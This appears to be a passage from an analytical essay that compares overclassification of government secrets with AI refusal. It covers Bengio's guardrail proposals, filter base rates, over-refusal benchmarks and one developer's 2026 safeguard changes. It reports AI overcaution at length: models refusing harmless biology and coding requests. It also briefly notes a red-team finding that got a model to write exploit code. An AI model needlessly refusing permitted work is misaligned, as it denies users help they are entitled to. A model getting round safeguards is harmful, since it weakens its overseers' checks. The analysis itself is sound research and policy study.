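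This is harder than reviewing old cables. The State Department could test its software against years of human decisions on similar documents, and its mistakes involve 25-year-old secrets. Mistakes about a new weapon could do harm immediately. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, thought automation could reduce misclassification but might also spread mistakes faster, or release individually harmless pieces of information that an enemy could combine. With a single reference, any needlessly cautious entry would also apply to the whole department.

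In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad authority to withhold controlled unclassified information from public-records requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. Transparency advocates warned that this authority could make the department much harder to scrutinize. It could also make classification reform look more successful than it is, since officials could classify less and still withhold just as much. Agencies already granted under half of public-records requests in fiscal 2025, the lowest share since 2010, according to New York Times data cited by Reason.

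The Pentagon's idea has some merit. The Moynihan Commission met officials who overclassified because they didn't trust other agencies, and a reliable way to protect sensitive information without classifying it might help with that. But the authority would need narrow limits, because officials would have the same reasons to overuse it as they have to overclassify.

### Penalties, rewards and a declassification tax

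Lauren Harper's September 2026 proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute aim more directly at incentives. She would have Congress fine the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and pay employees who successfully challenge a classification in good faith.

The fine needed to deter overclassification depends on how often auditors catch it. In the earlier model, an expected penalty of about 0.095 units for each needless secret would raise the selfish official's threshold from 0.1 percent to the right one, 2 percent. If auditors catch one needless secret in ten, the fine has to be about 1 unit, well below the 5 units he loses from a harmful release. If they catch one in a thousand, the fine has to be 95 units, or 19 times that loss. No agency would impose that, so regular audits have to come before fines. Fines that were too heavy could also push officials into releasing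 real secrets.

Paying employees for successful challenges would give them a reason to report the bad markings they already know about. But they might concentrate on trivial errors that are easy to prove, or have a friend make an error for them to challenge. Congress could reduce this risk by having another agency judge the challenges and by paying more for correcting a classification guide than for correcting one memo. The rewards in the 2010 Act went unused, which suggests that the payments should be mandatory.

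Harper also wants each agency to spend an amount equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification. Agencies other than the CIA reported $6.5 billion in classification costs for fiscal 2003, so this "tax" would have raised $650 million. But it would give agencies a reason to understate their costs, and the figures they report are already erratic. The tax on security clearance investigations alone would have fallen from $150 million in fiscal 2021 to $30 million in 2023.

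The money from the tax would help clear backlogs, but the tax probably wouldn't prevent much needless classification. One more classified memo adds almost nothing to an agency's security costs, so the tax would barely affect an official's decision to classify it. Security officials could also object that the tax would take money from protecting real secrets.

Another of her proposals would let the National Archives declassify other agencies' records once they are 25 years old. This would give the decision to people with less reason to protect the agency that created the records. They might also know less about which old details could still endanger someone, so the agency would need a short, fixed period to object.

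### Ranking the reforms by evidence

Defaults and deadlines have opened far more information than any other reform. The failures of the 1972 and 1991 versions help to show why the later one worked. The main doubt is whether they would work as well for newer secrets, more of which are still dangerous to release.

Independent review comes second. The evidence for it is cleaner in one way, because ISCAP and the agencies judge the same documents, but the panel decided on only 33 documents in fiscal 2024. It could have a larger effect if agencies learned from its reversals, but its reversal rate has stayed high for about 20 years, which suggests that they haven't learned much.

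Training officials and urging them to classify less come third. Agencies have tried both for decades, and the only apparent success is the fall in reported classification decisions after 2010, which has several better explanations.

Sanctions for overclassifying come last because there is almost no evidence on whether they work. They may still be more promising than training, since they would change the incentives that seem to cause the problem. A few agencies could try random audits with modest penalties, and the auditors could also count wrongful releases to check whether officials had become careless.

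## How does an AI system refuse by estimated harm, and when does it withhold too much?

An AI system can decide what to refuse by estimating the probability that its answer would lead to harm and refusing when the estimate passes a set limit, the harm threshold. It withholds too much when it overestimates this probability or when its threshold is too low for what is at stake. Even with good estimates, it may refuse many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Whether that is a mistake depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the withheld answers would be worth.

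### A predictor without goals

A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made the most detailed proposal for such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They worried that AI companies were building agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals, without knowing how to give them the right goals. A capable agent with slightly wrong goals might deceive people or resist shutdown. They argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, so they proposed a "Scientist AI" that would predict and explain events but have no goals of its own and do nothing except report probabilities.

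Bengio launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropists. The system was still in development in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so nobody knows yet how often a Scientist AI would refuse.

The 2025 design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that might explain the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight. The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If a doctor asks whether a drug will damage a patient's liver, the machine returns a probability and doesn't recommend anything.

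People could still misuse this system. Someone might ask it how to build a bioweapon, or keep asking what an agent would do next and then carry out the answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore want another Scientist AI to act as a guardrail, a check that every answer must pass before anyone sees it. The same guardrail could also check the actions that an ordinary AI agent plans to take. It works in three steps:

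1. It collects the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the answer or action violates at least one of them.
3. It blocks the answer or action if that probability is above the threshold.

After blocking something, the system could hand the task to a simpler AI with narrower powers, or refer it to a person.

The second step makes the guardrail stricter than it looks. Suppose a rule has ten plausible interpretations, and an answer has an independent 1 percent chance of violating each. The chance that it violates at least one is about 10 percent, so a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold would block it, although the answer would pass easily under any single interpretation. This protects people when the rule's authors meant something stricter than they wrote, but vaguer rules also lead to more refusals, even if the requests are no more dangerous.

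Bengio and colleagues also propose that the guardrail reject requests whose premise is extremely unlikely, especially if harm could result, because probability estimates that depend on very rare events are unreliable. This rule is reasonable when applied to an agent looking for loopholes, but it might also block a novelist's or military historian's strange hypothetical question.

### Guarding against the wrong theory

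Averaging can hide a danger that only one theory predicts. The mathematics for dealing with this came from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which compared the theories to a committee of wise people. One member is right about the world, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote could approve a dangerous action. The committee can protect itself by using any member's highest estimate of harm.

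A real list of theories includes some very silly ones, so the method uses only those that are plausible. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. A smaller α lets in more theories.

Let H be the harm, x the proposed action and its context, D the data so far, and τ* the true theory. Let w be the weight that the true theory had before the system saw any data, and δ the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

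P(H | x, D, τ*) ≤ the maximum of P(H | x, D, τ) over all plausible theories τ.

For every action at every point in time, the true probability of harm is guaranteed to be no higher than the most pessimistic plausible theory's estimate. The guardrail refuses an action whenever that estimate is above the harm threshold.

The bound works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. An unlucky run of data can make that theory look bad for a while, but Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of its weight ever falling below δ times its starting weight is at most δ. For example, if the true theory starts at 10 percent, its chance of ever dropping below 0.5 percent is at most 5 percent. A cutoff below that level therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of keeping the true theory on the list.

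Suppose a system has three theories about what would happen if it answered a request, and its harm threshold is 0.05:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Plausible when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.90 | 0.001 | any value up to 1 |
| Middle | 0.08 | 0.01 | up to about 0.08 |
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.4 | up to 0.02 |

The average probability of harm is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.08 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.4, or about 0.0097, which is well under the threshold, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the answer. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate refuses if α is 0.02 or less, because it then includes the pessimistic theory's estimate of 0.4. If α is 0.05, it excludes that theory, the highest remaining estimate is 0.01, and it allows the answer.

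Choosing α is therefore as important as choosing the threshold. If the three theories had started with equal weights, an α of 0.02 would give a guarantee of about 94 percent. But a system that tries to explain the whole world would have to consider a huge number of theories. If the true one started with a weight of one in a million, the same guarantee would require an α below 0.00000006. Theories with almost no support would then count as plausible, and at least one of them would probably predict disaster for almost any action.

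The case for the pessimistic refusal depends on how far we trust the weights. By the B/D rule for officials, a threshold of 0.05 suits a harm 20 times as large as the benefit of answering. By the average estimate, answering would do about 0.19 units of expected harm for each unit of benefit, so refusing would be a waste. The average would reach 0.05 only if the pessimistic theory's weight were about 12 percent, six times the stated figure. An error that large seems easy to make about a new biological technique, though not about a bread recipe.

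Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as their first open problem. Some simple theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the bound doesn't limit how often that happens. They suggest that a mentor could give the system evidence against such theories by demonstrating harmless behavior.

### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper also tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever had some of ten possible features, which the AI agent could see. A lever's average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and the agent began by treating them all as equally likely. It learned from every payout and favored levers that it expected to pay well.

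The ten-lever machine exploded if a single payout went over a limit, so the levers that tended to pay the most were also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues designed it this way to imitate a company whose profits conflict with safety. An episode ended after 25 pulls, after an explosion, or when the guardrail had forbidden every lever. They ran 10,000 episodes and compared three guardrails: one that used the average estimate, one that used the pessimistic bound, and one that was given the true theory.

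With α close to 0, the pessimistic guardrail forbade almost every lever. Explosions and rewards were both rare, even when the harm threshold was fairly loose. The agent learned only by pulling levers, so it had little chance to find out that a forbidden one was safe. With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at the loosest settings so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall.

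In between, the pessimistic guardrail performed much like the average one. It had more explosions and less reward at some settings, and fewer explosions and more reward at others. The experiment therefore shows that changing α trades harm against lost reward, but not that the pessimistic guardrail is better than the average one.

In this setting, every theory started with a weight of 1/1,024, so the bound gave no guarantee unless α was below about 0.001. The highest estimate was at or above the truth much more often than the bound required. But when α was large, it was usually too low for levers that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. Most of the cases where it was high enough involved safer levers, where an overestimate is less useful.

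The cheating guardrail allowed few explosions at strict thresholds but many at a threshold of 0.1, even though it was given the exact probability for every lever. If each of 25 pulls has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93 percent, so a threshold that seems cautious for one decision can be reckless for a long series of them.

The slot machine was also much easier than the real world. The list of theories was certain to include the true one, and a computer could check all 1,024. The only harm from stopping was the missed reward, whereas a person who gets no answer may go on to make a bad decision.

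### Harm compared with silence

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, changed the rule so that the system estimates the probability of harm both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds any answer that would multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

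Comparing the two cases avoids one kind of needless refusal. If the Lantern radar's range is already in a sales brochure, an enemy can find it whether or not an AI system repeats it. Answering adds almost nothing to the danger, so under this rule the system answers. A system that considered only the total probability of harm might refuse because the subject is dangerous.

Using odds creates a different problem. Suppose one answer raises the probability of harm from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, and another raises it from 10 percent to 20 percent. The first multiplies the odds by 10 and the second by only 2.25. With a threshold of 1 in log odds, the system withholds the first answer and releases the second, although the second adds about 11,000 times as much probability of harm. The 2026 paper sets a floor under very small probabilities, and a high enough floor would prevent the needless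 refusal. Preventing the dangerous release would require a lower threshold or a separate limit on the total probability.

Small increases in risk also add up. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and their effects add, they multiply the odds by about 22,000. This resembles the mosaic argument for classifying harmless facts, since each answer looks safe alone. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit for the system's answers as a whole, but do not say how to divide it among them. If designers made each answer's share small enough to be safe in the worst case, the system would refuse many requests.

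The paper's main theorem puts an upper bound of R × C on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They expect C to be small too, because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

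LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

By this definition, a system that refuses everything counts as perfectly safe. The theorem limits wrongful release but not wrongful withholding. A separate part of the paper argues that training will make the predictor accurate, which should stop it from overestimating harm. But a system with an accurate predictor could still refuse almost everything if its threshold for refusal were very low.

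### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose an AI system receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Its filter catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The system then refuses 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, and lets 5 harmful ones through. About 99 percent of the requests it refuses are harmless.

The filter flags 95 percent of harmful requests, but the probability that a flagged request is harmful is only about 0.94 percent. These two figures are easy to confuse. A system that used the second figure and had no other information about a flagged request would answer it if its harm threshold were 5 percent. To make the system refuse all 10,094 flagged requests, its designers would have to set the threshold below 0.94 percent.

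The filter might be worth using even though 99 percent of the requests it refuses are harmless. If refusing a harmless request loses 1 unit of benefit, the filter loses 9,999 units and prevents 95 harms, so it is worth using if each harm is worse than about 105 units. The harm from helping with a petty scam might be smaller than that, but the harm from helping make a virus more contagious would easily be larger. If each harm were a million units, the filter would prevent 95 million units of harm and lose about 10,000 units of benefit, so turning it off would be foolish.

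This assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. If half of the harmful users would find the answer elsewhere, each harm has to be worse than about 210 units. A threshold that is far too strict for one group of users can also work well for another. Among a million requests of which 1 percent are harmful, the same filter would refuse 9,500 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones, so nearly half of the requests it refused would be harmful.

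Checking flagged requests with a second filter would greatly reduce mistaken refusals. If the second filter had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, and the system refused only what both flagged, it would refuse about 90 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. It would miss about 10 harmful requests instead of 5. Real filters would do worse because both would often flag the same innocent chemistry questions, but even a partly independent check could spare thousands of people a refusal.

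### What accurate probabilities leave open

A system is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often harm occurs. Of all the requests to which it gives a 1 percent chance of harm, about 1 in 100 should lead to harm. A well-calibrated system may still fail to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In the example above, a system that gave every request a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated. It would refuse all million requests if its threshold were below 1 in 10,000, and answer them all, including the 100 harmful ones, if its threshold were higher.

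A system can also give well-calibrated probabilities for something other than harm. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model trained on human writing learns what people would say, which may differ from what is true. A guardrail trained on reviewers' decisions could predict perfectly whether a reviewer would call a request dangerous, and in doing so copy all of the reviewers' excess caution, as the State Department's cable software may do. The Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by treating "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as separate statements. Even then, its estimates are limited by its data, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize every important hazard.

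The right threshold depends on the size of the harm, but the formulas treat harm as something that either happens or doesn't. Suppose the benefit of answering is 1 unit and the threshold is 1 percent. The system refuses a request with a 2 percent chance of causing 10 units of harm, although the expected harm is only 0.2 units. It answers a request with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a million units of harm, although the expected harm is 1,000 units. Both decisions are wrong even if the probabilities are accurate. Designers could reduce this problem by defining several kinds of harm and giving each its own threshold.

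Someone also has to define harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave this to people. They write that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. They say their own definition doesn't have to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of the system, not the predictor. That may be fair for their safety argument, but it is less reassuring about refusals, because the guardrail decides what to refuse. A system that counts any injury as harm might refuse a question about sharpening knives, while one that counts only disasters that kill thousands could help with a burglary.

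Even a precise definition may be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce any finite string of text. It proves that a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can always decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof therefore rules out guaranteeing both zero wrongful releases and zero wrongful refusals for every policy. It doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet these errors, since the wrongly blocked outputs might be ones that almost nobody wants.

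The rules also leave out the value of the answer. If two answers raise the probability of harm by the same amount, the guardrail treats them the same, even if one would help a hospital treat a rare poisoning and the other would settle a bet. The American classification test similarly leaves out the benefits of disclosure. Designers could let the threshold rise with the estimated benefit, but the system would then also have to estimate how much each answer is worth and to whom.

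The 2026 paper assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. For example, a parent might ask whether the pills a child has just swallowed are dangerous. If the designers' definition of harm includes accidental poisoning, answering lowers the estimated probability of harm and the guardrail allows it. If the definition covers only deliberate misuse, the guardrail ignores the danger to the child and could refuse because of a small chance that the question came from a poisoner.

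## Do the incentives behind overclassification apply to AI refusal?

AI developers share some of the incentives of officials who classify documents. A harmful answer can bring lawsuits and investigations, while a needless refusal usually does the developer little harm. But developers lose customers when their models refuse too much, and they can find and fix their mistakes much faster than an agency can. So far some have blocked whole topics, as the comparison predicts, but they have also loosened rules within months, which agencies seldom do.

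### Who pays for each error

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported a further complaint about AI agents that hack computers. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." Florida had already sued in June, and the company faces dozens of private suits.

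The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It wanted records on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

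No state appears to have sued an AI company for refusing too much. Such a suit would be hard to win, because someone who got no answer can seldom prove what it would have been worth. Officials likewise face more risk from disclosing too much than from withholding too much. Refusing more questions would not resolve all of the states' complaints, though. They also say OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and a model that refuses every dangerous question can still flatter people.

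Unlike an agency, which loses nothing when a historian gives up on a record, an AI developer can lose a sale when its model refuses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic had received similar complaints and was loosening those safeguards in response.

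Developers can also measure refusals easily. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) put 542 biology prompts to 52 models ten times each and used software to grade the results, about 280,000 in all. The 2006 audit of withdrawn records took months to check far fewer documents. A developer can then change its refusal threshold for every user at once, whereas correcting a classification guide does not change the markings on documents people have already stamped.

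The model of the selfish official also needs to change for a company, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose it collects 20 percent of the value of its answers and would bear 5 percent of the damage from a pandemic that its AI helped cause. Its selfish threshold would be 0.20/0.05, or four times the right one, so it would refuse too little. Now suppose a milder but embarrassing harm costs the company twice the actual damage, through lawsuits and bad publicity. Its threshold would be 0.20/2, or a tenth of the right one, so it would refuse too much.

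These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a selfish company would be too strict about embarrassing answers and too lax about catastrophic ones. Yet some of the strictest safeguards are in biology, where the worst harms are catastrophic. Either the companies care about more than their own losses, or they fear that the government will intervene.

### Users with little market power

Customers can put pressure on a developer only if it wants their money. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with small AI systems called classifiers that screened every request and sent most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal."

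In August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for their research, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to the older model. In September Anthropic also relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*.

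We should expect roughly that if a developer listens most to its largest groups of customers. Software companies spend heavily on AI and many people have medical questions, while academic biologists are few and have small budgets. Anthropic offers a cheaper plan to academic and nonprofit laboratories, but biologists and chemists on it can't use the Fable models for their work. Students and independent researchers have even less influence, and so do scientists abroad, since at first only American organizations could use the less restricted version of the September model.

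But professional virology is more dangerous than reading a blood test, so a developer that ignored money might have loosened its rules in the same order. A fair test, which nobody seems to have published, would compare groups who ask equally risky questions but spend different amounts.

### Six predictions

If the incentives behind overclassification carry over, we should see the following. These are inferences from the record of classification, not findings about AI:

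- Developers tighten their thresholds after incidents and seldom loosen them.
- They block whole topics instead of estimating the harm of each request.
- They copy old rules into new systems.
- They refuse harmless requests to hide where the boundary lies, as the CIA did when it removed harmless papers along with sensitive ones.
- They keep refusing after the information has become public.
- Nobody counts the wrongful refusals.

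### Counting the refusals

The last prediction is mostly wrong. Researchers have counted over-refusals since at least 2023, when XSTest tested models on 250 safe prompts that looked unsafe. A larger successor, OR-Bench, found that models which blocked more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

That tradeoff may have weakened for ordinary requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 models, which refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of harmless prompts. A model's refusal rate on these prompts was almost unrelated to how often it helped with harmful ones. One model protected nobody when it refused to build a website on the grounds that it would feature "debatable content."

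In 2026, three groups tested AI refusal in biology. The harmless part of BioTIER has 144 prompts, including basic questions about risky subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set are for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, on a protein from a fairly dangerous microbe, and on a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard.

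| Test | Harmless or routine requests | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | General requests | 0.26% | 40.7% |
| Marshall and colleagues | 144 biology prompts | About 0% | 23.7% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 protein-design requests | 0% | 91.5% |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 61 research tasks | 7% | 74% |

A few models account for the high refusal rates. In BioTIER, most models answered over 98 percent of the harmless prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the most. In RefusalBench, 13 of the 19 models refused 6 percent or less of the requests about human proteins.

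The results also depend heavily on the test. In RefusalBench, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 percent of the harmless requests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 58 percent. In BioTIER, each refused about 2 percent or less. One reason may be that asking a model to design a protein looks riskier than asking about one, but differences in how the researchers accessed and graded the models probably matter too. Weidener and colleagues give two definitions of a refusal, one of which counts off-topic and cut-off answers.

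The average refusal rate in a developer's own report can hide a much higher rate in one field. A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 put refusals of harmless requests at under 1 percent. But if 1 harmless request in 1,000 is about protein design and a model refuses 77 percent of those, those refusals add less than 0.1 percentage points to its overall rate.

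Anthropic's August update provides a better estimate from a real product. If the update removed 85 percent of the biology blocks without relaxing the standard for what counts as dangerous, at least 85 percent of the earlier blocks had stopped requests that the company now considers safe to answer. No classifying agency seems to have admitted anything comparable. But Anthropic did not publish how many people those blocks affected, and nobody has measured how useful the missing answers would have been.

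### Whole topics instead of harm

The evidence fits the prediction about topics. Anthropic wrote that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The blocks became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user as saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made."

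In BioSecBench-Refusal, nearly every combination of model and software refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task asked for small proteins that would bind to cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task asked for help producing a protein without naming it, and only the attached file revealed that it was a toxin. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues concluded that the systems were reacting to wording.

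The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers filled the routine tasks with alarming words and hid the hazards in data. They also don't claim the routine tasks are perfectly safe. But someone with bad intentions would also avoid alarming words, which an honest scientist has no reason to do.

Much of the unnecessary refusal comes from a filter outside the main model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks before they reached the model, and the model refused another 4 percent. The filter has to be fast and use little computation because it checks every request. This looks more like officials accepting the default marking because they are in a hurry than officials overclassifying out of fear.

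RefusalBench found a similar pattern across types of task. For harmless human proteins, the Claude models refused 10 percent of requests to predict a structure and 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme. Design is riskier than prediction, so the type of task is a crude indicator of harm, but it doesn't reflect what the user wants to design.

Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did better, refusing 3 percent of the requests about human proteins and 82 percent of those about the most dangerous group. But the researchers sorted the proteins using government lists and database labels, so Grok may just have been using a better category rather than estimating harm.

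### Tightening and loosening

The clearest example of tightening after an incident began on June 12, 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The government lifted the order on June 30. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

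Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. That one safeguard failure had cost Anthropic over two weeks of sales, so the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to Tom's Hardware, so customers got more needless refusals.

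But Anthropic loosened the rules two months later. It said users of its coding tool would see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions, partly because it now let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities, which is close to what had caused the trouble in June. So some of the drop came from allowing more, not from better detection.

Refusal rates also rose and fell among other developers' models. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again on July 2, using risky prompts that they thought ordinary users should not get answers to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46 percent of them in the first test and 74 percent in the second. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67 to 52 percent and Grok 4.20's from 80 to 68 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's hardly changed. On harmless prompts, none of the four models' refusal rates changed by more than about 2 percentage points.

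The claim that developers seldom loosen their rules is therefore wrong, at least for 2026. It might hold for less competitive periods, or for subjects that few customers care about. Looser rules aren't always an improvement, since GPT-5.5 and Grok became more willing to answer questions that the testers considered dangerous.

### Old rules, decoys and public facts

Some evidence suggests that developers copy old rules. The most common choice was the same for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on all 141 RefusalBench requests. Anthropic also gave the more capable Mythos 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Mythos 5. But unlike an analyst who copies an old classification marking, Anthropic first tested the new model and concluded that it still fell short of the next risk tier.

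The prediction that AI companies block harmless requests as decoys, to hide where the boundary is, has almost no support. Anthropic does block some requests that are very likely harmless and calls this a safety margin, but it says it does so because its classifier can't reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The company published a diagram of the margin and tells users when a block occurs, which would be odd if it wanted to keep the boundary secret. Concealment might still be an unstated reason, because people who want to misuse a model do look for its limits.

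People who test refusals are more secretive. Wintermute and colleagues released only 2 of their 107 tasks and restricted access to the rest, citing normal biosecurity practice, although they had adapted 61 of the tasks from published papers. Keeping tasks secret also stops developers from training a model to pass the test, so it is useful even when the tasks are harmless.

Models sometimes refuse to discuss public information. In September 2026, a researcher and a colleague asked six models about a method for removing human cells from a patient's sample so that laboratories can find the DNA of whatever is causing an infection. The models could search for published papers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Claude Opus 5 and four models that anyone can download answered, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). One of the two top-graded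 reports cost five cents, and the refusal cost about half as much.

One question is only anecdotal evidence, but the refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal also involved published methods. Refusing to help with a published method can sometimes make sense, because a capable model could combine scattered papers or correct a user's mistakes. The missing test is to ask a system about the same fact before and after its publication. If its refusals don't change at all, they probably don't depend on what the user could find elsewhere.

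### Partial answers

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called "safe completions" with its GPT-5 model. It had mostly trained earlier models to comply or refuse according to how dangerous the request looked. The new method instead penalized unsafe content in the answer, with larger penalties for worse violations, and otherwise rewarded the model for being helpful. A model trained this way can explain how a disease spreads and leave out the laboratory details that would help someone spread it.

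This resembles releasing a document with a few lines blacked out, which would have solved the problem with the family day memo. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer and more helpful, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. The company was testing its own method, but the approach is sensible because it allows a partial answer instead of only a full answer or a refusal.

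It can't help when an outer filter stops the request first, as happened with many of GPT-5.5's routine tasks. It is also harder to measure. Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench often answered requests from the most dangerous group while hedging or leaving things out. A simple refusal rate counts those answers as full compliance, whether the model left out the dangerous part or the useful part.

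### Access for vetted users

Anthropic also has two programs that relax its safeguards for people it has vetted, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's program for security work, wrote in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's was similar. By late 2026 vetted organizations could use Anthropic's newest model for both kinds of work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

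Vetting helps because it lowers the share of requests that are harmful. In the earlier example, where 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, the filter was worth using if each harm was more than about 105 times as bad as a needless refusal. If vetting cuts the harmful share to 1 in a million, each harm has to be over 10,000 times as bad. Most laboratory accidents wouldn't be that bad, though an engineered pandemic might be.

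Vetted access risks becoming too narrow a compartment. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. By September it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrollment soon. A large drug company can wait and fill in forms more easily than a graduate student.

Credentials don't prove good intentions either. In September 2026 Anthropic published case studies of misuse that included scientists using Claude for biological weapons research, according to *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026). A government weapons program would probably employ highly qualified people.

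### Are stricter rules justified?

The best defense of stricter refusals is that AI models are becoming more dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards off and found that it had stronger hacking abilities than any model the company had released before. Anthropic still placed it in the lower risk category of its own framework, so the test shows growing danger but not extreme danger.

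If a new model can do ten times as much harm and its answers are no more valuable, the right threshold falls to a tenth of what it was. Even with the same threshold, the model should refuse more often, because its help is more likely to make an attack succeed. But the same skill also helps defenders find security flaws in their own networks, and if the benefit of its answers also grows tenfold, the right threshold doesn't change.

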